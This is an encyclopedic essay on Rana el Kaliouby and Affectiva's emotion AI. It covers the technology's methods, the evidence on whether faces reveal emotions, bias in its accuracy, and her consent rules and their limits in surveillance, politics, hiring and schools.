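# Rana el Kaliouby on emotion AI, consent and human-centric AI

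## Who Rana el Kaliouby is and how emotion AI works

Rana el Kaliouby (born 1978) is an Egyptian-American computer scientist and entrepreneur known for her work on emotion AI, software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as facial movement or tone of voice. In 2009 she co-founded Affectiva, which sold this software first to advertisers and then to carmakers. She was its chief executive when the Swedish firm Smart Eye bought it in 2021. She now invests in AI start-ups and hosts the podcast *Pioneers of AI*. Emotion AI is her term for a field that academics already called affective computing. Rosalind Picard, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the older term in 1995 for research on machines that recognise, respond to or simulate emotion.

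### Career

El Kaliouby studied computer science in Cairo, where Picard's book *Affective Computing* drew her to the subject, and after her master's degree she went to Cambridge for a doctorate. She traces the problem she set out to solve to a night in the laboratory there when she was homesick and in tears. Her computer had information about who she was, where she was and what she was doing, but "it didn't have any idea of how I felt", she said in 2019 in *Software that detects how you feel*, on the technology podcast Should This Exist?. She was also using the computer to write to her family, and her mood did not reach them either. From the start, she objected both that computers miss what their users feel and that they strip feeling out of what people send each other.

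El Kaliouby met Picard in 2004, when Picard visited Cambridge. According to *Reading Your Face* (Hackford, 2020), the two applied for a US National Science Foundation grant to build an aid for autistic people, but the foundation at first turned them down as "too ambitious". Picard persuaded her to build it anyway, and el Kaliouby moved to the MIT Media Lab. Companies soon wanted the technology for other purposes. When the pair asked the lab's director, Frank Moss, for money to hire more students, he told them the work was no longer research and they should start a company, as el Kaliouby recalled in Masters of Scale's *What AI needs to focus on right now* (2024). She had been about to apply for faculty jobs.

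El Kaliouby and Picard founded Affectiva in 2009. Picard left in 2013, and el Kaliouby became chief executive in 2016. Her memoir, *Girl Decoded*, which also tells the story of the technology, came out in April 2020.

In May 2021 Smart Eye (2021), a competitor of Affectiva in the car market, announced that it would buy the company for $73.5 million. According to MIT Media Lab's *Emotion detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M*, about $6 million of that was cash and the other $67.5 million was new Smart Eye shares, some of them payable up to two years after closing. El Kaliouby became Smart Eye's deputy chief executive. She still held that post in March 2024, when Nanos (2024) profiled her for the Boston Globe in *From helping people on the autism spectrum to improving driver safety*, but she has since stepped down. Her podcast started in September 2024.

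### The Cambridge thesis

El Kaliouby's doctoral thesis, *Mind-reading machines* (2005), turns the night in the laboratory into a research problem. She calls existing interfaces "mind-blind", a term psychologists use for people who have trouble attributing mental states to others. Earlier programs mostly coded single facial movements or sorted faces into six basic emotions, such as fear and disgust. She thought these emotions were of limited use because a person at a computer is more often concentrating or puzzled than afraid. She built her system to recognise six other states: agreeing, concentrating, disagreeing, interested, thinking and unsure.

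Her system used a face tracker to follow points on the face and extract small movements of the head, brows and mouth. Statistical models of sequences then grouped those movements into displays such as a nod or a smile. For each mental state, another model used about two seconds of displays to update the probability of that state several times a second. To measure how much a display revealed about a state, she took how often it appeared in that state and subtracted how often it appeared in the others. A score of 1 would mean the display was a perfect sign of the state, and 0 that it was no sign at all. A head shake scored 0.42 for disagreeing, while a nod scored 0.28 and a smile only 0.17 for agreeing. No single display was a strong clue, so the system needed combinations of displays and their timing.

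The training videos came from a DVD that psychologists at Cambridge had made to teach autistic people to recognise emotions. Thirty actors performed the states, and a clip was included only if eight of ten judges accepted it. When tested on each of 164 clips after training on all the others, the system picked the right state 77.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. El Kaliouby then tried it on 88 clips of 16 untrained volunteers she had filmed at a computer-vision conference, with people walking about behind them. Accuracy fell to 63.5% overall and to 26.7% for "thinking". Eighteen people who judged the same clips averaged about 54%, and the best of them did about as well as the system.

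These were respectable results for 2005, but everyone in both sets was acting, so a correct answer meant that the software had named the state someone was trying to perform. El Kaliouby herself wrote that no "code-book" maps expressions to mental states. She criticised systems that assume one expression per emotion, because the same expression may mean different emotions and the same emotion may show in different ways.

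### From a face to an emotion label

Affectiva's commercial software rests on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks facial behaviour down into numbered movements, or action units: action unit 4 is a furrowed brow, action unit 12 the pulling up of the lip corners. The system itself covers only the mechanics of the face. Human coders can apply it by watching video, but this is very slow, and Affectiva's first achievement was to automate it. McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues (2016), in *AFFDEX SDK*, a paper that el Kaliouby co-wrote, set out the steps:

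1. A standard face detector draws a box around each face in the picture.
2. The software locates 34 landmarks, fixed points on the face. If it cannot place them with enough confidence, it ignores that face.
3. It describes the texture of the skin around those points, and a trained classifier for each facial action turns the description into a score from 0 (absent) to 100 (present).
4. It combines the action scores into scores, also from 0 to 100, for seven emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt.

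The first three steps are expression detection, which means recognizing that a face moved in a certain way. Trained people can check the result against the video. The last step is emotion inference, a claim about what the person feels, which nobody can check from the video alone.

A later version of the software, which Bishay, Preston and colleagues (2022), in *AFFDEX 2.0*, described after the sale, replaced the older classifiers with neural networks but kept this order. It also shows plainly what the inference consists of. Each emotion score is a weighted sum of action-unit scores. For anger, with a weight *w* for each unit, it looks roughly like this:

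anger = *w*₄·AU4 + *w*₁₅·AU15 + *w*₂₄·AU24 − *w*₁·AU1 − *w*₂·AU2 − *w*₁₂·AU12

A furrowed brow, lowered lip corners and pressed lips increase the score, while raised brows and a smile reduce it. The team derived the weights from a companion table by Friesen and Ekman that lists which action units go with which emotion, so the link between movement and feeling came from psychological theory, not from asking filmed people how they felt. This link is also simpler than the one in the thesis, which modelled how displays unfold over time and dropped the basic emotions altogether.

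If both lip corners rise in a smile, the software registers action unit 12. If the cheeks also rise and the eyes narrow, it registers action unit 6 as well. El Kaliouby reads the pair as a Duchenne smile, usually "a true spontaneous smile of enjoyment", as she put it on *Should This Exist?*. If only one corner rises, the software scores a smirk, which in her view has very negative connotations. Detecting these movements is a separate step from interpreting them as enjoyment or something negative. In the same interview, she said that getting from action unit 12 to a word for a feeling is the harder part, and that the science of it is "less well understood".

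The podcast's host, Caterina Fake, ran Affectiva's phone app on a well-known 2017 BBC interview in which a small girl dances into her father's study while he is live on air. He seems to grimace as he pushes her gently back, and the app showed 100% joy. Fake took this as the father's delight in his daughter. But the app had detected only facial movements that matched its pattern for joy, and an embarrassed man trying to keep his composure on television might well make the same movements.

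Affectiva added voice analysis later, once carmakers had become interested. Heuer (2021), in *Rana el Kaliouby's quest to make more humane technology*, reports that Affectiva trained the voice software on customer-service calls in English, German and Chinese. The software measures how fast and how loudly someone speaks and whether the pitch varies or stays flat, but ignores the words. Here too, the conclusion that a lively voice means excitement is an interpretation of the measurements.

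### Training data and accuracy

Affectiva collected most of its faces over the internet, by filming people through their own cameras while they watched advertisements. MIT News reported about 1.7 million facial expressions from 70 countries in 2014, and Heuer found that by early 2021 the company was counting 9.8 million faces from 90 countries. These totals are a poor guide to the amount of training data, because a classifier of this kind learns from examples that people have labelled. For the 2022 version, trained coders had marked the action units in about 55,000 videos. Bishay and colleagues used 40,900 for training, 5,900 for tuning and 8,200 for testing.

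The content of the data mattered as much as the amount. El Kaliouby told Should This Exist? that in the early years, clients in China complained that the software did not work on Chinese faces. The company found that its data had no examples of a slight, polite smile common among Asian viewers, and added some.

The 2016 paper mentions a test on 10,000 images but gives no accuracy figure, while the 2022 paper gives many. Its main measure is the chance that the software scores a random example of a facial movement higher than a random example without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The old version averaged 0.84 across 20 facial actions and the new one 0.88. Scores for individual actions ranged from 0.97 for the lip-corner pull to 0.71 for a dropped jaw.

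| Group | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| African | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| South Asian | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Caucasian | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Aged 18–24 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The ethnic gaps had nearly closed by 2022. The gap for older people had not.

These numbers all concern expression detection, and the evidence on inference is thinner. Bishay and colleagues report that their emotion scores beat published rivals on a public set of videos with emotion labels, after excluding clips of people talking and clips whose label was not a basic emotion. They also added two states that matter to advertisers, sentimentality and confusion. The company's ad testers picked advertisements they considered sentimental or confusing, and the team looked for combinations of action units that viewers of those advertisements showed more often. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, accuracy at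 distinguishing confusing advertisements from others was 0.86, and the figure for sentimental advertisements was 0.79. It was only 0.60 for finding the sentimental moments within an advertisement. Such a score can be useful for comparing advertisements across a large audience but still be a poor guide to what one viewer felt at one moment.

### What the technology has been for

The first use was the autism aid. *Affective Computing and Autism* (2006) lists the difficulties it was meant to ease, such as reading other people's nonverbal cues, judging whether a listener is interested, and avoiding long monologues on a narrow subject. El Kaliouby and Picard designed glasses that analyzed the expressions of the person opposite, rather than those of the customer wearing them, and gave the wearer a hint, for example that the listener looked bored and it might be time to ask a question.

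Affectiva made its money from testing advertisements. Procter & Gamble was an important early partner and, according to Hackford, took the company into 19 countries. In a typical test, paid participants agree to be filmed by the company while they watch an advertisement, then fill in a survey. The software scores their faces and shows the client how the audience as a whole responded from moment to moment. Each test also added to Affectiva's collection of faces. Smart Eye said that 70% of the world's largest advertisers used the product by the time of the sale. But the income was not always enough. In 2011 the company was within months of closing, yet it turned down an investor who wanted the software for surveillance.

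Carmakers then asked whether the technology would work on drivers. In 2018, Affectiva launched a product for cars, with cameras and microphones pointed at the driver and passengers. Driver monitoring, which checks whether a driver is drowsy or distracted, needs much less emotion inference than an advertising test because a camera can see signs such as closed eyes or a head turned away from the road fairly directly. Affectiva also offered carmakers more than this, including detection of signs of agitation, which does require inferring emotion.

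Smart Eye's growth now comes from cars. Its *Interim Report Q2* (2026) shows that automotive revenue rose from 42 million to 93 million Swedish kronor in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from software licences as more cars with its systems were produced, while its behavioural research business shrank by 7%. Regulation also helps, since European Union requirements for driver monitoring and distraction warnings took effect for new vehicle models on 7 July 2026, according to Smart Eye's *Delårsrapport Q2 2026* (2026). Evertiq's *Smart Eye får två nya DMS-order värda 75 miljoner kronor* (2026) reports that a Korean carmaker placed two more orders for driver monitoring in November, worth an estimated 75 million kronor. Smart Eye also sells software that monitors the whole cabin, and this year it presented a way to monitor vital signs without contact.

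Smart Eye now uses the Affectiva name mostly for products outside cars. In an August 2026 press release, Smart Eye (2026) listed "Affectiva's Emotion AI" under media analytics, the testing of advertisements and other content. Its subsidiary iMotions also sells the face-reading software to developers and researchers, and iMotions' *Affectiva SDK* page lists advertising tests, user research, driver monitoring and health studies as possible uses.

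## What a face can reveal: her claims and the scientific dispute

El Kaliouby's case for emotion AI has four steps:

1. Most human communication is nonverbal.
2. Facial expressions and tone of voice carry information about what a person feels.
3. Software can read these signals.
4. Machines that deal with people should therefore read them.

She argued for the last step in an interview at the 2026 South by Southwest festival, which appeared as Masters of Scale's *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*. She said AI has come a long way in IQ but lags in EQ, her shorthand for emotional and social intelligence, which matters "arguably even more" in people. People with more EQ make better managers, partners and friends, she said, and she believes the same is true of technology. The first step is badly exaggerated, but this conclusion could still be right.

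### The 93% claim

El Kaliouby said on Should This Exist? in 2019 that 93% of communication is nonverbal and only 7% is in the words, so a text message loses 93% of the signal. She gave the same split at South by Southwest, where she included facial expressions, intonation, gestures and posture in the 93%.

The numbers go back to two small experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967. In one, with Morton Wiener, people listened to recordings of single words. Some were warm ("dear"), some neutral ("maybe") and some hostile ("terrible"). The speakers varied their tone as well, so that word and tone often clashed, and the listeners judged the speaker's attitude. Tone swayed them far more than the word did. In the other, with Susan Ferris, Mehrabian kept to the word "maybe" and paired recordings of it in different tones with photographs of faces that showed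 liking, dislike or neither. The face counted about one and a half times as much as the voice. Mehrabian and Ferris then combined the two results:

perceived liking = 0.07 · words + 0.38 · voice + 0.55 · face

The 93% is the sum of the weights for voice and face. Neither experiment varied words, voice and face together. Listeners heard one word at a time and judged only how much the speaker seemed to like someone. Mehrabian has written that the equation applies only when people are talking about their feelings or attitudes.

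The experiments do support the claim that listeners tend to go by tone of voice when it clashes with a word. This is a reason to think software that works only from text will sometimes miss how a person feels. But the experiments don't measure how much is lost in general, and many messages, such as a text saying that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, lose almost nothing when the reader can't see the sender's face.

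### From expression to emotion

Most of the scientific dispute is about the second step, inferring an emotion from a face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that people can do this, and named Affectiva among the companies that claim to do it by machine. The lead author, Lisa Feldman Barrett, is a psychologist at Northeastern University. Some of her co-authors had based earlier studies on the view that the paper tested.

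For a scowl to be a good sign of anger, people must scowl most of the time when they are angry, which the review calls reliability, and rarely when they are not, which it calls specificity. Both must hold across cultures and situations, and researchers need independent evidence that the person was angry.

Barrett and colleagues judged reliability from a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers showed people something meant to evoke an emotion, such as a film clip, usually asked them what they felt, and recorded how their faces moved. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes. The figure for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%, so angry people scowled about a third of the time at most. By the review's standard, anything from 20% to 39% is weak evidence of reliability, though the results were still better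 than chance for most emotions.

Specificity is harder to assess, because most studies did not report how often people made the face without having the emotion. One striking case is the Duchenne smile, which el Kaliouby usually takes as a sign of enjoyment. The review cites two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other made a Duchenne smile, and interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Other studies found that people can make this smile on purpose when they are not happy.

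One objection is that a film clip in a laboratory may cause only mild annoyance, which would hardly show on anyone's face. Barrett and colleagues found similar results in natural settings, but they concede that nobody has an objective measure of anger. Researchers mostly have to rely on participants' own reports, which weakens studies on both sides of the dispute, including those behind the 22% figure.

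Defenders of the older view, which goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, put more weight on how people interpret faces. A reply to Barrett on the Paul Ekman Group's website cites strong agreement between cultures, including a remote one in New Guinea, when people match photographs of faces to a list of emotion words. It says researchers have replicated the result nearly 200 times. This is evidence that people share an idea of what an angry face looks like, but it doesn't show how often angry people make that face. People who pose an emotion on request also match the predicted patterns much more closely than people who are feeling one. In Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, Barrett explains this difference by saying that if you ask someone to show how they would look after a cousin's death, you are asking for a stereotype.

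Even the agreement on labels is weaker when people can choose their own words. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) still gives the wide-eyed, gasping face as a possible sign of fear, but research that Barrett and colleagues cite found that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see it as a threat.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the predicted expressions are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state, but they do not claim that faces are meaningless. The European Union later cited this doubt about reliability and specificity when it banned some uses of emotion recognition. In a commentary on the review, the psychologist Jessica Tracy and others argued that expressions can carry meaning without matching six emotions one to one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression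 Research Outlined in New Report* describes their proposal to measure the body, the voice and head movements along with the face. El Kaliouby eventually reached a similar position.

### How much a scowl tells you

Software that labels a scowl as anger needs the probability of anger given a scowl. The 22% figure is a probability in the other direction, of the expected face given the emotion. Bayes' rule connects the two:

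P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) · P(anger) / P(scowl)

Suppose a camera watches people at work and the software detects every scowl perfectly. Suppose also that people scowl in 30% of their angry moments, a value chosen from the review's range. The other two figures are invented: people are angry 5% of the time, and they scowl 10% of the time when they are not angry, because they are concentrating or confused.

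Out of 1,000 moments, a person is angry in 50 and scowls in 15 of those. The person also scowls in 95 of the other 950. So 15 of the 110 scowls, or about 14%, occur when the person is angry. A scowl is evidence of anger, since it raises the chance from 5% to 14%, but software that reads every scowl as anger would be wrong about six times out of seven. It would also miss 35 of the 50 angry moments.

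Different invented inputs change the answer a great deal:

| Share of moments that are angry (invented) | Scowling when not angry (invented) | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 2% | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 75% |

The second row shows why it matters that so few studies report false positives. If people almost never scowled for other reasons, a scowl would be fairly good evidence of anger even though most angry people don't scowl. The third row might describe people who have just been insulted. Among them, a scowl is strong evidence of anger, but mainly because anger was already likely before anyone looked at their faces.

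### Her answer to the critics

El Kaliouby has conceded much of this. In the interview where she called the step from movement to feeling "less well understood", she said a furrowed brow often signals "confusion or anger", which are very different things to report to a client. She also said there are hundreds of types of smile, including sad, embarrassed and flirting ones. When the host relayed a worry from OpenAI's Sam Altman that such software might one day expose thoughts people want to hide, she replied that she could detect a nod or a smile but had "no idea what's going on in your head". She meant this as reassurance about privacy, but it is hard to reconcile with selling scores for joy and anger, unless those scores only describe how a face looks.

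El Kaliouby came closest to replying directly to Barrett when she interviewed her about the review on Affectiva's podcast. The company advertised the episode by claiming to be a leader in "mapping contextual variability with multiple signals". In other words, it accepted that context matters and said its technology took account of it.

This is a sensible answer in principle. In a car, a scowl combined with a raised voice and a near miss with a lorry is much better evidence of anger than a scowl alone. But accepting this answer means giving up the idea that a face alone reveals the emotion. It also doesn't fit Affectiva's 2022 face software, whose formulas for the basic emotions have no term for the situation, so anyone who uses the software's scores has to supply the context.

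Better machine learning has not ended the dispute either. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (November 2026) reported that scientists had hoped AI would settle how to classify emotions, and presented Barrett's reasons why it has not. The article gives the example of a Canon subsidiary in Beijing that in 2020 fitted its office with doors that opened when someone grinned. Such a door only needs to detect an expression, so it works just as well when an employee fakes the grin.

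### Tests of the software

The claim that software can read expressions has better support, at least when people exaggerate them. *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG* (Kulke, Feyerabend and Schacht, 2020) checked Affectiva's software against electromyography (EMG), which records muscle activity through electrodes on the skin. Twenty students at two universities in Göttingen imitated 60 photographs of happy, angry and neutral faces, once with only a camera recording them and once with electrodes over the muscles that raise the lip corners and lower the brow.

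The two methods agreed well. The software's smile and brow scores correlated with the muscle recordings at 0.76, and its joy and anger scores at 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because these figures pool happy, angry and neutral trials, they mostly show that both methods can distinguish a deliberate smile from a deliberate scowl.

On Affectiva's scale from 0 to 100, the raw joy score averaged 68 when students imitated happy faces, but the raw anger score averaged only 9 when they imitated angry ones. This gap is not visible in the correlation because Kulke and colleagues used the difference between joy and anger divided by their sum, so a small anger score counts as clear anger if joy is near zero. A client who looked at the anger score alone would have seen little sign of anger. The students did not have to feel anything, so the test could not check whether the software infers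 emotions correctly.

Spontaneous movements are a harder test. In *Measuring facial mimicry* (2024), Westermann, Schäfer and colleagues showed 33 people short videos of faces that turned happy or angry, and asked them to empathise without imitating. People tend to copy such expressions slightly anyway, and electrodes on the participants' faces picked up a response to both kinds of video after about 400 milliseconds. Affectiva's software detected the smiles about 800 milliseconds later than the electrodes did. It missed the response to anger, registering neither anger nor a lowered brow.

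Some of these movements may have been too small for any camera to record, which would be a limit of reading faces from video rather than of Affectiva's software in particular. Westermann and colleagues describe a training set of about 27,000 coded videos, half the number used for the 2022 version, so newer software may do better. Still, detecting a slight frown that someone is trying to suppress is the sort of ability that makes the technology sound powerful.

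Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) ran eight commercial programs, including Affectiva's, on 937 videos of posed and spontaneous expressions, and asked people to judge the same clips. The programs matched the intended emotion in 48% to 62% of cases, and the human observers did better overall. The best programs came close to people on posed faces, but accuracy fell on spontaneous ones. Kulke and colleagues note that Stöckli and colleagues (2018) also found Affectiva's software less precise on natural expressions. Even these scores overstate how well the programs infer emotion, because the "correct" answer was the emotion that an actor tried to show or that a film clip was supposed to cause.

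### Bias and the limits of more data

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, raised two objections to Affectiva on Should This Exist?. The first was that face-analysis software is more accurate for some people than for others. She had tested systems from several large companies and found that Amazon's classified Oprah Winfrey as male, while Microsoft's captioned a photograph of Michelle Obama as a boy. Someone had also told her of an employee at a large technology company who could book only the conference rooms whose face recognition worked on her. If software makes such basic errors on some faces, its inferences about those people's feelings will be worse. Her second objection, which Barrett also makes, was that it is contested whether anyone can measure an internal state from an outward expression at all.

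The host then asked el Kaliouby how she guarded against bias. She said that an algorithm trained on middle-aged white men will learn their expressions and do badly on others, and that a more varied team is more likely to notice who is missing from the data. Her example was that Affectiva's early data lacked the polite smile, which had led clients in China to call the software "rubbish". She said that adding examples "fixed the problem".

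Adding training examples is a plausible way to fix unequal accuracy. A program trained on few examples of a movement, or few faces of a certain kind, should improve with more of them, and by 2022 the gaps between ethnic groups in Affectiva's own tests had nearly closed.

Buolamwini's other objection remains unaddressed, and the polite smile illustrates it. The same muscle pulls the lip corners whether someone is pleased or only being courteous. To teach software the difference, somebody has to look at each smile and decide which kind it is, and that person can't see the feeling either. They might label a delighted viewer with a small smile as merely polite. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* makes this point about Affectiva's labels for disgust. Trained coders marked whether they saw disgust in an image, so the labels describe expressions but don't establish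 what the people in the images felt.

With ten times as many labels of this kind, the software would agree more closely with the coders, perhaps equally well for everyone, but it would also repeat any mistake the coders share. To test the inference from expression to emotion, Affectiva would need recordings of people in ordinary situations and separate evidence of what they felt. It would then have to count how often each expression appeared without the emotion.

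## Consent and the uses she refused

El Kaliouby's rule is that companies may use emotion AI only on people who know that software is analysing them, agree to it and get something of value in return. She told CustomerThink, a website about customer service, in 2020 that Affectiva never did anything without people's explicit consent. At a 2022 conference held by From Day One, she said the company wanted to be "clear that there's a camera and that people consent to that".

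Affectiva applied the rule to its customers too. She said on Should This Exist? in 2019 that licensees could not use the software "for use cases where people are not consenting".

She has not always put it so strongly. In Smithsonian magazine's *Smile, Frown, Grimace and Grin* (2015), she said users should always have to opt in, meaning that nothing is recorded until they agree. But in *Computers can now read your emotions*, a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, she asked only that people have "the option to opt out". Under an opt-out rule, the software runs until someone objects, and people who don't notice the camera won't know to object. She asks for opt-in consent in her other statements, so that is the fairer reading of her position.

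### The 2011 offer

The rule's best-known test came in 2011, when Affectiva was a couple of months from shutting down. According to el Kaliouby's account on Should This Exist?, the venture arm of an intelligence agency wanted to invest about $40 million in the company, mainly to use the software for surveillance and lie detection. When she and Picard started the company, they had discussed such uses at Picard's kitchen table and decided to stay out of surveillance, although they thought it could make "a ton of money". Affectiva turned down the investment and later raised money from other investors.

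El Kaliouby has told the story several times. A 2018 Associated Press report, published in The Star as *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?*, included it. She returned to the subject in April 2026, when the MIT professor Sinan Aral interviewed her for Pioneers of AI's *ChatGPT doesn’t want you to email your ex*.

| Telling | Who approached | Sum | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, The Star | A "CIA-backed" venture fund | None given | "Spying on people" |
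| 2019, Should This Exist? | Venture arm of an intelligence agency | About $40 million | Surveillance and lie detection |
| 2022, From Day One | A major intelligence agency | $40 million | Surveillance |
| 2026, Pioneers of AI | Governments | "Millions" in funding and possible revenue | Surveillance and lie detection |

The main points of the story are the same in every version, though the 2026 one may cover several approaches at once. But el Kaliouby is the source of every version, and none of them names the fund or cites a document or a second witness. The sum needs the most caution. By 2020 she had raised a little over $50 million for Affectiva, according to the biography that CustomerThink printed, so a single investment of $40 million in a company about to miss its payroll would have been extraordinary. She may be describing what a fund said it was willing to invest rather than a formal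 offer.

Her reasons have also shifted. In 2019 and 2022 she said surveillance went against the company's core values. In 2026 she said Affectiva had refused it because "there were no guardrails" and no regulation, which suggests she might accept it if regulation were good enough.

In 2022 she described another case, in which a city wanted to install cameras everywhere and use Affectiva's software to pick out suspicious behaviour. After a heated debate that weighed school shootings against the risk of discrimination, the company concluded that the technology wasn't ready yet. The consent rule should have made this debate unnecessary, because a city cannot get permission from everyone who walks past its cameras. *Choose How You Feel; You Have Seven Options* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2017) refers to an interview in which she described adding the software to existing street cameras to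 measure the "emotional wellness" of neighbourhoods. If the essay reports her correctly, she was open to some uses of public cameras as long as the purpose was benign.

### Political work

El Kaliouby told Aral that Affectiva was often asked to work in politics, including on polling, and felt strongly that the technology could easily be misused to manipulate how people vote. Affectiva's earlier record is more mixed.

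In October 2012, the day after the third debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, the company put five clips of about a minute each on a website, which *New Scientist* promoted on its front page. There, 237 people opted in to being filmed by their webcams and said after each clip which candidate they preferred. McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues analysed the 611 usable videos in *Measuring Voter’s Candidate Preference Based on Affective Responses to Election Debates* (2013). They split each video into ten stretches and trained a classifier on the most positive expression in each stretch and the total amounts of smiling and smirking in the video. It identified the preferred candidate 73.8% of the time for eligible voters and 75% of the time for those with no party or an independent affiliation, compared with 50% for guessing.

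The classifier predicted what viewers said just after watching a clip, not how they would vote. The viewers had chosen to take part, and Democrats supplied 37% of the videos while Republicans supplied only 8%. Still, McDuff and colleagues saw "much potential" in applying the method to political advertisements.

El Kaliouby then promoted the software for that purpose. In *Joni Ernst Makes 'Em Squeal*, a 2014 post on Affectiva's blog, she and Kross wrote that it could give campaigns a moment-by-moment reading of voters' "subconscious emotion responses" to their messages. With permission, they had filmed a small number of Iowa voters watching two advertisements from that year's Senate race. The Republican Joni Ernst's advertisement, which compares Washington to hogs in need of castration, scored 73 for emotional engagement, and her opponent's attack on her scored 69. They asked which emotions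 draw voters to a candidate or drive them away, and invited readers to work with them to find out. In 2016 the video-interview company HireVue used the software to analyse Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in their debates, and Affectiva publicised this on its site in *Watch This AI Platform Assess Trump's and Clinton's Emotional Intelligence*.

So Affectiva did not refuse political work from the start. It may have begun turning campaigns away later, or it may have distinguished its own research from paid work for a candidate. In 2026, el Kaliouby gave no dates for the refusals.

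The debate study and the Iowa test both followed the consent rule, but the rule covers only the people who are filmed. A campaign that adjusts an advertisement to their reactions will then show it to millions of people who haven't agreed to anything. The problem isn't new, since ordinary advertising tests and focus groups work the same way, but the webcam method is much cheaper and, if it works, picks up reactions that viewers would not report.

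Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, worried that advertising could manipulate people by responding to their feelings, making them want things they don't want to want, such as Oreos at midnight. When the host of Should This Exist? put this to el Kaliouby, she agreed that the technology could be used this way, but said "we're already in this world" because companies already use personal data to target advertisements. She was most worried about politics, and imagined an autocratic leader using a viewer's smirk at a political message against that viewer. The debate study had measured smirks, among other things.

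### People who cannot easily refuse

Consent means most when people can refuse without consequences. An employee asked by a manager, or an applicant asked by a prospective employer, may not have that freedom.

El Kaliouby said at the 2022 conference that emotion AI in the workplace "could be like Big Brother" if deployed in the wrong way. In the same answer, she said that as a leader she would love to know whether her team was engaged, and whether people were "stressed or depressed or lonely". She had told CustomerThink much the same in 2020, adding that a leader can ask people how they feel but many won't say, and that nobody would collect the data without consent. Freely given consent would be hard to get. Employees who would not tell their manager that they are depressed have no reason to agree to software that would reveal it, unless they feel they can't refuse. Reporting only an average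 for a large team would help, since the manager would not learn about any one person, but people could still feel pressure to take part.

Job applicants are the clearest case, because Affectiva's software seems to have been used on them. In *How AI Helps Recruiters Track Jobseekers' Emotions*, a 2018 *Financial Times* report, Nilsson wrote that HireVue had added emotion recognition to its video interviews about two years earlier, drawing on Affectiva's emotion database, and had sold its service to Unilever. HireVue later acknowledged that its assessments analyzed facial expressions, but said these were a very small part of what it assessed. Affectiva's page about the presidential debates confirms that the two companies worked together, though it does not mention applicants.

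Nilsson also asked who makes sure applicants know. The emotion AI companies all said it was up to employers to be open about how they used the technology, and none checked whether employers were. "That decision is not up to us," said Gabi Zijderveld, Affectiva's chief marketing officer. "We create the technology." A year later, el Kaliouby described consent as a condition of the licence.

HireVue stopped analysing faces in 2020. It said it did so because visual analysis "no longer significantly added value", according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The change became public in January 2021 along with an outside audit of the company's algorithms, which Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) covered. HireVue now says on its website, in *Our science*, that it scores the transcript of what a candidate says and not facial expressions.

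El Kaliouby still liked the idea in 2022, when she called video applications "cool" and said algorithms could use voice and face to choose which videos a human interviewer watches. She said such an algorithm "isn't biased against a particular gender or age or ethnic group". That contradicts what she had said in 2019 about biased training data, and Affectiva's software was still less accurate on older faces in 2022. The public is much less keen. *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence*, a 2020 paper from Partnership on AI, an industry body that el Kaliouby took part in, cites a British poll in which only 4% approved of analysing applicants' faces for mood and personality.

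Pupils have even less power to refuse. El Kaliouby is enthusiastic about software that detects when a student is confused or bored and adapts the lesson "just like an awesome teacher would". When a child uses a learning app at home, a parent can agree to it and can also delete it. In a classroom, a parent who objects may have to ask the school to switch off a camera that covers thirty children. A pupil who knows the software scores attention may also learn to look attentive.

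Some uses also involve people who are never asked, such as those whose faces the autism glasses read. PBS News Hour filmed a trial in 2016 in which Matthew Krieger, aged eight, wore Google Glass running Affectiva's software and practised looking at his mother, who had signed him up. She could consent for both of them, but his classmates' consent could not be assumed, and the licence terms as el Kaliouby states them make no exception for classmates. There is a good case for an exception, since most people read their classmates' faces without asking and the glasses only help the wearer to do the same. But that case depends on the glasses keeping no recording and showing their hints about emotion only to the wearer.

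In the 2026 interview, she wished for an AI assistant that would recognise people by computer vision and link them to her LinkedIn contacts, like the assistant in *The Devil Wears Prada* who whispers an approaching guest's name to her boss. This raises the same problem without the medical reason. The guest would have no say, and the software would identify them as well as read their face. When Aral said that users had hesitated to connect their email to a similar product, el Kaliouby agreed that trust is "a big issue". They were discussing users' trust, but such assistants would also use other people's messages and faces.

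### Three objections

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave Should This Exist? an example that consent does not easily cover. Someone feels a flash of anger, recovers and does the right thing, but is in trouble for "wrong think" because software caught an expression too brief for a person to see. El Kaliouby replied that she could not read thoughts, and that she hoped people would be motivated to share these signals and not feel obliged to mask them. If people end up keeping "a poker face all the time", she said, "then I think we failed". This is a reasonable aim for a product that people choose for themselves, but it does not protect them from an employer or a government, which can use the software whether or not they see any benefit. The software can do this damage even if it is inaccurate, as long as someone in authority believes it.

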